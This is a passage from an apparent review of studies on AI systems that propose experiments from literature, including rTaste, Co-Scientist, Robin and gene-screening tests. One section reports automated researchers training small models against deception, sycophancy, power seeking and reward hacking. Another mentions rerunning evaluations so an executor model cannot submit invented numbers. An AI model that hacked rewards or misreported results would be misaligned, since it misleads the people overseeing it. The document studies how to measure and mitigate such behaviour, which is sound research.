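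They conclude that the field makes a proposal easier to audit without improving its quality. The claim about auditing is reasonable, because a reader can compare the eventual result with a written commitment, although nobody measured whether this saved time or prevented disputes. The claim about quality is true of adding the field to a finished proposal. Because the rest of the text was the same in both versions, the comparison doesn't show whether having to write a falsifying result leads a model to design a better test. Testing that would require two sets of new proposals, one written with the requirement and one without it.

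Nobody ran any of the 800 proposals. A test can look small and decisive on paper but fail because the measurement is too noisy or the baseline code doesn't work. *HARPA* (2025) describes a system that learns from such outcomes, and its proposals succeeded more often when an automated researcher carried them out.

### Would the proposals have been the same without the papers?

Lit2Test compares the quality of proposals, but it can't show how far they depend on the literature, because no condition removed the four papers or replaced them with others.

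The closest thing to a control was a few crude proposals, assembled by a program from keywords and templates, that were mixed in with the real ones. Gemini preferred the real proposal in all eight of its comparisons, and the students spotted the crude one in 11 of 12 judgments. But any competent model could beat a template without the papers, so these results don't show whether the papers helped.

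The model may have needed only the statement of the open problem to write much of the test. "Does retrieve-then-reason help beyond what more retrieval already gives?" already names the two methods to compare. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals*, adding papers to a research question hardly changed Qwen2.5-14B's score. If the same is true here, a model given only the open problem and the resource limit would write nearly the same test.

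Memory could also have helped the models that wrote the proposals. *ALR²* and *ChatQA 2* both date from 2024, well before those models, so the models' training data may have included both papers and perhaps later work on the same question. There was no answer key, so recalling a particular paper earned no automatic credit, but the judge could still rate a remembered experiment as a good proposal.

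*ResearchStudio-Idea* roughly compares ideas generated with and without access to literature. Zhao and colleagues gave several systems 100 topics, and a model judge ranked four ideas per topic, awarding 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.56 from a single prompt. With web search and a general procedure for finding gaps between papers, it averaged 2.57, although its ideas overlapped less with earlier work. IdeaSpark, using the same model, averaged 3.87, but it combined search, several rounds of checking, and advice drawn from almost 2,000 conference papers, so the cause of the gain isn't clear. The judge received only each idea's title, motivation and method, not its falsification plan.

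The fourth system, GPT-5.5 with a single prompt and no search, came last on every topic. It produced nearly the same template for each one. Yet its ideas scored highest for novelty, because they were too vague to match any particular earlier paper.

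## Running every follow-up experiment that models proposed

In *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments, predicted each result, and ranked the experiments. Other models then tried to run all 415, including the lowest-ranked ones, whereas nobody ran the Lit2Test proposals. Researchers normally run only the proposals they like best, so they rarely find out whether they would have learned more from the ones they rejected.

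### What the models had to commit to

The seven seed papers were all about language processing, and the oldest was two months old when the models worked on them in early October. Each model received one paper's full text, images of its pages and its code, and it could search for other papers. Kanke gave it no summary or suggested research gap. Its instructions were to use the paper as inspiration for novel research and to choose its own questions.

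The model then wrote five *registrations*. Each states a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, a method and a *registered event*, which is a single statistic passing a threshold set in advance. For the contract experiment, the statistic could be the points lost by reasoning first on full contracts minus the points lost on single pages, and the event could be that this difference is greater than 5. A program can check a registered event, whereas Lit2Test accepted a falsifying result with a direction but no number.

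Once the registrations were final, the model gave each event a probability and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

Four of the models were large (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and two were smaller (GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3). Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies, for a total of 84 *conditions*. The provider of Opus 5.5 refused the request in one condition, and the other 83 produced five experiments each.

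### Separate models for running and judging

| Role | Models | Task | Hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol | Write the code for one experiment and run it on one GPU for at most 45 minutes | Who proposed it, its forecast and its rank |
| Novelty judges | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Search for earlier work that already answers the question | The result |
| Auditors | Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Decide whether the code follows the registration and the evidence is valid, and rate the research value from 0 to 3 | The seed paper, who proposed the experiment and who ran it |
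| Reviewers | The same three models as the auditors | Say how the experiment relates to the seed paper, how obvious it is and what the result says about the hypothesis | Forecasts, rankings, audits and novelty labels |

The same two executors ran every model's experiments, so a weaker model's poor coding did not count against its ideas. The executors completed 412 of the 415 experiments, 397 of them at the first attempt. The auditors rejected 18% of the experiments that Opus ran, and 3% of those that Sol ran, as unfaithful or invalid. Kanke alternated the executors between papers, so each ran some of every model's experiments.

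After each run, Kanke deleted the executor's results and reran its evaluation on a new machine. Only the second result counted, so an executor could not submit an invented number. In 403 of the 407 experiments with two values to compare, both runs agreed on whether the event had occurred. A rerun repeats any mistake in the code, so the auditors had to find those.

An experiment is *sound* if most auditors found it both valid and faithful to its registration. It is *valuable* if their median rating was 2 or 3, and *new* if neither novelty judge found close earlier work.

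Models made all of these judgements. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant one defect in a copy of each of ten experiments from the first seed paper. The auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms about the originals. They agreed moderately on research value (a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69), but in one pair, agreement on faithfulness was hardly better than chance (0.09). Among the novelty judges, Opus found close earlier work for 28 experiments and Sol for 117, so the number that count as new depends mostly on Sol's judgements.

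Two of the three auditors were also models under test. All three saw an experiment's results before rating its value, which may have affected their ratings, since experts' ratings of ideas can also change after people carry out the ideas.

### Lists of obvious follow-ups

To find out which experiments were obvious, Kanke asked each of the six models to read a seed paper and list ten follow-ups, without searching or looking at the code. That gave 60 suggestions per paper, probably with many repeats. The two novelty judges then compared the agents' experiments with these lists, and at least one judge found a match for 181 of the 415 experiments, or 44%.

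A match means that a model could have had the idea from the paper alone, without its code or any other literature. An obvious follow-up can still depend closely on the paper, so a match doesn't mean that the model ignored it. An experiment that isn't on any list is harder to interpret, because the agent may have found it by searching, or it may be an idea that would have come eleventh on a list. A few generic suggestions could account for some of the 181 matches, so it would also help to know how many experiments match lists written for a different paper.

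The reviewers sorted the completed experiments by their relation to the seed paper. About 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction that the paper suggested. "Built on" includes any test of the paper's method for a property or side effect that the paper makes no claim about.

Only 14 experiments, about 3%, repeated a result, tried it on another model or dataset, or investigated why it occurs. The standard generic proposal, "test on more models and datasets", was therefore rare. The prompt's request for novel research probably discouraged it. But experiments that explain a result, such as the contract experiment, were also rare, since they are included in the same 3%.

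The reviewers also estimated how many of ten researchers in the field would think of each experiment. Kanke calls an experiment *beyond the paper and non-obvious* if at least two reviewers agreed that few or none would think of it, that the paper neither reports nor names it, and that it builds on the paper or opens a new direction. This definition fit 126 experiments, including 73 of the 194 that were sound, valuable and new. A fifth of the 126 were on one of the lists, so the two measures of obviousness don't fully match.

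### Why an obvious check can be worth running

For one seed paper, the four larger models started with the same experiment in all eight of their conditions. That paper, *Flash-dLLM* (Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen, 2026), speeds up a kind of language model that fills in masked text several tokens at a time. Tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together, so the method drafts them and then checks the less certain ones in a second pass, each with the earlier drafts filled in. It accepts a draft only if the second pass picks the same token with a probability of at least γ, for example 0.8.

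An appendix proves a limit on how much the result can differ from choosing those tokens one by one. For a single token, the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event) is at most 1 − γ, or 0.2 in this example. For a block of *m* tokens, it is at most 1 − γᵐ, which is already 0.67 for five tokens.

The algebra is short and easy to check, but it assumes that the second pass gives the same probabilities as one-by-one decoding in the same order. The method reuses stored values that are only approximate for some positions, so this assumption could fail in the actual program even if the proof is correct. An experiment can test it by running both procedures on the same text and comparing the probabilities. Agreement would support the paper's claim, while a difference would mean that users can't rely on the guarantee.

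Most readers would want to see this check, and nobody had published it. Obviousness counts against an idea mainly when testing whether a model can find something people would miss, and it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the method.

Such checks are also cheap. Proposing, running and rerunning five experiments with a single agent cost $15.31 on average, or about $3 per experiment. Still, a laboratory that ran every experiment eight agents proposed would pay for much the same check eight times.

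### Two styles of proposal

| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | On a list of obvious follow-ups | Checks a claim in the paper | Beyond the paper and non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 16 | 14 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 19 | 8 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 37 | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 38 | 33 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 38 | 9 | 13 |
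| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 33 | 14 | 12 |

The four larger models produced similar numbers of sound, valuable and new experiments, but the kinds of experiment differed. Astra and Sol proposed two thirds of those that went beyond the paper and were not obvious. About half of Opus's experiments checked a claim in the paper.

Each condition ran only once, so small differences between models are weak evidence, and the overall quality ranking of the four larger models changed from paper to paper. The evidence for a difference in style is much stronger. The share of experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper was 48 percentage points higher for Astra and Sol than for Fable and Opus (95% interval 29 to 66), and it was higher on all seven papers. Each reviewer's answers showed the same difference, including those of Opus, so favouritism by one reviewer can't explain it.

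The less obvious experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, but they were not clearly more worth pursuing. The reviewers recommended a larger study more often for experiments proposed by Fable and Opus than for those proposed by Astra and Sol.

The smaller models had a different problem. Luna's experiments were sound as often as Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave *informative* evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's. Evidence counts as informative if at least two reviewers read it as for the hypothesis, against it, or mixed. Luna's experiments often worked as planned but left the question open, which suggests that Luna is weak at turning a question into a test.

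### Passing a threshold and learning something

A registered event does not necessarily mean that the experiment succeeded, as one of the seed papers shows. *AURORA-LM* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which a generating network produces lists of numbers and a decoder turns them into words. The decoder finishes its training on numbers computed from real text before the generating network begins to learn, so it never trains on that network's mistakes.

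Four conditions tested whether those mistakes harm the decoder more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. But the gap exceeded the required threshold only in the three conditions where it was 5 percentage points, and not in the fourth, where it was 8.

The type of threshold matters as much as its height. Suppose the loss in the contract experiment is 6 points smaller on single pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The event occurs if the registration compares the estimate with the threshold, but not if it compares the lower end of the interval. Astra and Sol used the end of an interval for 122 of their 140 experiments, while Fable and Opus did so for 5 of 135. Events occurred in 25% of the sound experiments from Astra and Sol and in 52% of those from Fable and Opus.

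Scoring models by how many events occurred would therefore have favoured those that set easier tests. It would also have missed a lot of evidence, because half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur were still informative, mostly because they counted against the hypothesis. Conversely, the reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments whose event did occur. This can happen if the estimate passes the threshold but rests on too few cases, or if something the test relied on turns out to be false.

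### Scoring the forecasts

Before making its forecasts, an agent had read the paper and designed the experiments, and could also have examined the code and searched the literature. To find out how much this helped, Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the seed paper and the five registrations and asked it for the same forecasts.

The *Brier score* measures how accurate the forecasts are. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gives an event, and *y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *N* forecasts is

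Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the loss on single pages will be more than 5 points smaller. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if that happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If the model believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

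The table compares each agent with its fresh copy. The "constant" column gives the approximate score for assigning every experiment the same probability, equal to the share of that model's events that occurred. Nobody could have known this share in advance, but the score shows how hard each set was to predict.

| Model | Events that occurred | Constant | Agent | Fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
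| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

Astra's score is low partly because its strict thresholds were rarely met, and rare events are easier to forecast. Luna did worse on its own experiments than the constant forecast would have.

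On average, the agents scored 0.006 lower than their fresh copies (lower is better), with a 95% interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a slight harm. The agents' average of 0.192 was 0.048 better than a forecast based only on how often events had occurred for the other six papers. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, so a laboratory that wants a forecast could ask several models instead of relying on the one that designed the experiment.

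This doesn't show that reading and searching were useless. Each registration had to be complete enough for a separate executor, so the text the fresh copy read could already include whatever the agent had learned from the literature. Kanke acknowledges that the design may partly account for the result. The comparison measures only what an agent knew but left out of its registrations. It can't show whether searching led to a better experiment, and no condition had agents propose experiments without searching.

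### Other evidence on predicting results

Earlier work found that papers help models predict results only under some conditions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two published ideas had performed better. An answer that changed when the two ideas swapped places counted as wrong. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without any papers, 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs helped much more, bringing accuracy to 77.0% on the full test set. On 45 pairs about language processing, majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system.

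Models can also rank hypotheses by likelihood without giving good probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a forecast based on the overall share of hypotheses that were supported, partly because the models used only a handful of distinct probabilities.

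Fable and Opus gave probabilities that were too low in *rTaste*, but language models are often overconfident in other studies. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents build models to forecast simulated financial returns. When three commercial agents reached a positive conclusion, they estimated on average a 59% to 69% chance that their model would beat the historical mean, but it did so only 35% to 48% of the time.

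In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for the score their code would achieve. Depending on the version of the system, between 32% and 61% of the actual scores fell within the predicted range, and most of the others fell below it. The predictions didn't improve during a run, even though the agents could see how their earlier ones had turned out.

### Ranking experiments in the order they were written

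The agents tended to write obvious experiments first. The first of their five experiments was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of conditions, compared with 35% for the fifth. The agents then ranked the experiments in much the same order as they had written them. Their top choice was the experiment they had written first in 47% of conditions, compared with 20% expected by chance.

An agent's top choice was the experiment that the auditors ranked most valuable in 38% of conditions, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. Always taking the first experiment on the list would have worked about as well. The agents' advantage over that rule was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Their top choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

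An agent may rank its first experiment highest because it wrote down its favourite idea first. But the ranking prompt listed the experiments in the order the agent had written them, so a preference for the first item in a list would produce the same result. Shuffling the list before asking for a ranking would separate the two explanations.

The agents also seem to have favoured experiments that were likely to work. The event occurred for 47% of their top choices and 29% of their last choices. The auditors had similar preferences. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and they ranked sound experiments higher when the event had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Their agreement with the agents may therefore reflect a shared preference for obvious experiments that work.

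Kanke told the agents that all five experiments would run, so the ranking did not affect which ones ran. The agents might reason more carefully if they had a limited budget for experiments.

Models can choose well when the goal is fixed and they have suitable information. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) had models pick three promising changes out of 16 by predicting how much each would help. When models were given research knowledge from the same research environment, the gain they lost by missing the best candidate fell by 58.2% on average. With knowledge from other environments, it fell by 52.2%. Every candidate in that study had a measurable gain to predict, but the agents in *rTaste* had to decide which questions were worth answering, and no single number measures that.

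### Teams and single agents

In a team, two copies of the model independently read the seed paper, searched the literature and drafted experiments. A third copy criticised the drafts once for validity and feasibility. A fourth, the lead, produced the final five experiments by keeping, revising or merging drafts. Neither the critic nor the lead could search the literature or read the code.

Teams produced 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments per set of five than single agents did, but the interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so the gain is uncertain. Teams also cost more, at $23.93 per set, and produced 11 such experiments per $100, compared with 13 for single agents. The two smaller models gained the most from working in teams, producing about one more such experiment per set at roughly the same cost as working alone.

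The extra discussion had little effect on which questions the experiments addressed. Teams checked the paper, matched the obvious lists and went beyond the paper about as often as single agents, but they more often compared the end of a confidence interval with the threshold and gave lower probabilities. The critic's instructions may explain this, since they covered validity and feasibility but not whether a better question was available.

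### No human baseline and only one paper

Nobody gave human researchers the same seven papers and limits, so it is hard to say whether 44% is a high share of obvious experiments. A group of doctoral students might match the lists more often.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does provide a human baseline, but for designing experiments on a given problem, not for finding a worthwhile question in a paper. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts and the models eight research problems, each with a measurable score. The expert or model designed experiments one at a time, and Opus 4.8 wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts, which took 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So at least one current model can design experiments as efficiently as experts when it knows the goal and sees each result before planning the next step.

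*rTaste* does test that, but with only one seed paper at a time. An agent could search for a second paper whose results conflicted with the first, but it didn't have to, and the reviewers never recorded whether an experiment depended on findings from more than one paper. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well models relate findings to each other, which is the step that produced the contract experiment.

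The models also never proposed experiments without the seed paper. The lists show which ideas a model can get from the paper without searching further, but not which it would have had anyway. If the models also wrote lists from the topic alone, the same matching procedure could show how many of the 415 experiments needed the paper.

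## Literature-based proposals that were tested in biology, materials and alignment

Proposals from Google's Co-Scientist and from Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, worked in cell experiments. Nature then published papers on both systems in May 2026.

A successful experiment shows that a proposal was good, but only changing the model's inputs, such as by deleting papers, can show what the model relied on. The same is true of the materials-growth case in Google's *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), where a growth recipe that works is a good one but its success doesn't show where the model found it.

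### Medicines for leukaemia and liver scarring

Co-Scientist is a system of agents built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist gives it a research goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers. The agents search the web, write hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs, then give the scientist a ranked list. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes three laboratory tests of these hypotheses.

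For the leukaemia test, the system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists read its 30 highest-ranked candidates and chose five, preferring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, produced half its full effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar.

Doctors had already tried binimetinib, with limited success, in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it as a first treatment instead. The cell experiment shows that the drug is active against leukaemia cells, but not whether giving it first would help patients more.

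For the next, stricter request, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and it received no expert feedback. Experts chose three drugs from its list, and one, KIRA6, was clearly active. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α. According to Co-Scientist's own review, other researchers had studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. The proposal therefore combined a published link between IRE1α and the leukaemia with a known drug that blocks IRE1α.

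| Cells | Half-maximal concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

At best, the drug looks promising for some forms of leukaemia, because two of the four leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the comparison cells, TK6. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in dose between TK6 and one of the other leukaemia lines, KG-1a.

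Success rates of three out of five and one out of three are also hard to interpret. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some dose, and the article gives no success rate for drugs that the oncologists chose without Co-Scientist or drew at random from the same list.

In the liver test, Co-Scientist looked for ways to treat scarring by changing how cells switch genes on and off. The scientists told PsyPost that they had given it a single prompt (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*). Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, each of which proposed a type of gene regulator to target. Drugs that target two of the three types reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown liver tissues without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

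Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent that reviews hypotheses in the system, with and without literature search. They gave it ideas that were already published, which should score low for novelty. The agent scored them 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with it, so search helped it recognise old ideas. This comparison doesn't show whether search helped the system propose KIRA6 or vorinostat, because the agent only judged ideas it was given. Web search is also one of several strategies the system uses to generate hypotheses, but the main article doesn't report its contribution separately.

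### How much of the bacterial answer was already published?

The third test concerned pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They depend on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so researchers were puzzled to find the same cf-PICIs in many species.

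A team that included José Penadés and Tiago Costa had worked out how cf-PICIs enter different species but had not yet published the answer. A cf-PICI builds its own shell and can use tails from different phages. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, put the question to Co-Scientist as a test. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts.

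*A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (Horizons, 2025) reports that the researchers had withheld their result because of a pending patent, so the model can't have memorised it. The system did, however, receive Costa's research question, introduction and list of references, according to Horizons. The Nature article describes this input as minimal background information.

That background included a 2023 paper in which the same team showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, so the main mechanism was already in the input. At the time, the researchers believed a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

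| Part of the answer | Available before the test? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs occur in many bacterial species | Yes, this was the puzzle |
| They build their own shells and take phage tails | Yes, in the team's 2023 paper |
| Using the tails of diverse phages lets them reach more species | No, this was the unpublished result |

Penadés has said that all the necessary information was already in print, but scattered across different publications. Co-Scientist's contribution was to connect that information, which is the third of the four steps from papers to an experiment. This was still valuable because the team had taken years to reach the answer. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher quoted by Horizons, was not surprised that a model could combine existing information into something new, and regarded the study as more of a showcase.

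The model could have succeeded by reading the 2023 paper carelessly. The paper seemed to limit cf-PICIs to tails from the same cell, and this assumption had held the researchers back. A model that overlooked the limit would have found the right hypothesis more easily than one that accepted it. The model might also have questioned the limit deliberately, and we can't tell from the correct answer which happened.

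Rerunning the system without the 2023 paper would help show whether it relied on that paper. The researchers would also have to block the paper from web searches, and even then Gemini might remember it from training. Changing what the paper reports would be more informative. For example, if an edited version said that cf-PICIs build their own tails, a system that relied on the supplied paper should no longer propose that they borrow tails.

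### Robin and the follow-up to its own result

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss with few treatments. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's Crow and Falcon agents search and summarise papers, and its Finch agent analyses laboratory data. People carry out the experiments between the literature search and the data analysis.

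The preprint *Robin* (2025) reports that the system proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear away debris. It then identified ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use for another purpose, as a way to do this. In the laboratory, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris. The Nature version (Ghareeb, 2026) includes tests in human retinal cells.

After the first result, Robin proposed measuring which genes the drug made more or less active. Finch analyzed the data and found that ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, was more active.

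Robin's proposal to measure gene activity was a genuine follow-up experiment, but an obvious one. Biologists routinely do this when a drug has an unexplained effect, so a model could suggest it without knowing anything about ripasudil or the retina. Choosing ABCA1 as a possible explanation depends much more on the data. The increase in ABCA1 activity does not yet prove a mechanism, because it could occur without causing the improvement. A more decisive experiment would be to block ABCA1 and check whether ripasudil still worked.

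FutureHouse said that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed this class of drug for the dry form of the disease. Some people replied online that the idea was obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse acknowledged in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the idea was not a bold leap and needed further validation.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses from both systems as straightforward claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Such a claim is easy to test, and making one depends largely on a wide knowledge of drugs and diseases. It takes less analysis than explaining why two experiments disagree, which is the aim of the contract experiment.

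### Agents that search for better alignment training

Laboratory biology allows only a few attempts, but Anthropic's automated alignment researchers made 1,601 because each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. These are the agents mentioned earlier that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how they work.

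1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They write a shared survey in which each entry is a recipe for one method.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, and search the web again.
3. Each agent chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
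4. A monitor checks the code, and the agent trains a small open model with it.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see. The cycle then repeats for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Improvement on each benchmark was measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so a method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The agents' total was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

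The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a score instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. However, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject methods that caused drops of this size.

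Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours per idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. It took them 6.4 hours on average.

This is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't mean that a typical agent proposal was better than a typical researcher proposal. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. With even ten experiments, the researchers would probably have fixed some of these problems.

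The agents' proposals stayed close to well-known work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, but Opus 4.8 would have learned both techniques in training, without any survey.

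### The same agents without the literature review

Chen and colleagues tested the agents without the literature review. They repeated the search for sycophancy methods with parts of the system removed and recorded the best score among the first 150 methods.

| Web access | Literature survey | Agents see each other's results | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
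| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the agents had the survey. Agents with the survey closed 8.7 percentage points more of the gap. This is direct evidence from an intervention, and it suggests that the literature is useful.

The evidence is weak, though, because each row in the table is a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeating the same setup changes the score by more than these differences. Removing web access while keeping the survey also appears to raise the score by 6.1 points. Either web access hurt performance, or chance can produce differences nearly as large as the survey's apparent benefit.

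Without the survey or the web, the agents still achieved 89% of the complete system's score. They could draw on what Opus 4.8 had learned about alignment training and on the results of their own experiments. For a well-studied problem with quick, reliable scores, these may be enough to find a good method. The survey could matter more for a recent problem that the model's training data didn't cover.

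Another comparison varied the starting idea. The agents began with one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the starting idea mattered little once the agents could run many experiments. Both groups read the same kind of literature survey, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the papers.

### Replacing real results with scrambled ones

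A system that designs follow-up experiments should also take the results of earlier experiments into account. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether language models do this and found that the models they tested did not.

The task was to find genes that affect a particular process in human cells, such as the production of an immune signal. The researchers used five datasets in which other scientists had already switched off more than 18,000 genes one at a time and measured the effect. A *hit* is a gene whose effect exceeds a threshold. In each of five rounds, the model chose 128 genes. The researchers then looked up the results and added them to its prompt, so it could use the hits to choose better genes in the next round.

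The scrambled version of the prompt assigned results to the wrong genes and changed nothing else. If the model chose genes X, Y and Z and only X was a hit, the prompt might report that only Z was. The prompt kept the same gene names and range of results but no longer contained useful information about which genes mattered. This is a cleaner intervention than deleting a paper, which also shortens the prompt and removes the paper's vocabulary.

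The table gives the average number of hits after five rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the three models in this comparison. The "random choice" column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 640 chosen genes by the share of hits among 18,000 genes. The last two columns are for statistical methods that had the real results.

| Dataset | Random choice | Claude, real results | Claude, scrambled results | Linear UCB (Llama, Qwen) | Gaussian process |
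|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 35, 93 | 147.8 |
| IFNG | 33 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 72, 74 | 23 |
| Carnevale | 34 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 38, 31 | 22.2 |
| Sanchez | 33 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 39, 31 | 27.6 |
| Sanchez Down | 33 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 42, 41 | 30 |

Claude found slightly more hits in total with scrambled results (270) than with real ones (265). On four datasets it did better than random choice either way, so it must have used prior information about which genes were likely to matter. That information explains its success, and the results of earlier experiments added nothing measurable. Without the scrambled comparison, a reader might have taken the 78.8 hits on IFNG as evidence that the model was designing its experiments well.

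The two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, also did no worse with scrambled results. This is less informative for Qwen, which performed close to random choice on most datasets and so had little room to do worse.

### How the statistical methods use results

Both statistical methods start with a list of numbers for each gene, taken from inside a small language model. Genes that the model treats as similar have similar lists. The methods then learn from the results which kinds of gene tend to be hits.

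*Linear UCB* (upper confidence bound) gives each untested gene a score:

score(x) = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here *x* is the gene's list of numbers. The first term predicts the gene's effect, using weights θ fitted to the results so far. The second term measures uncertainty and is larger for genes unlike those already tested. *A* summarises the tested genes, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one gene has a predicted effect of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while another has 0.4 and 0.3. With α = 1, their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the method selects the second gene, which might have a larger effect than the first. Testing it will also improve the method's predictions more.

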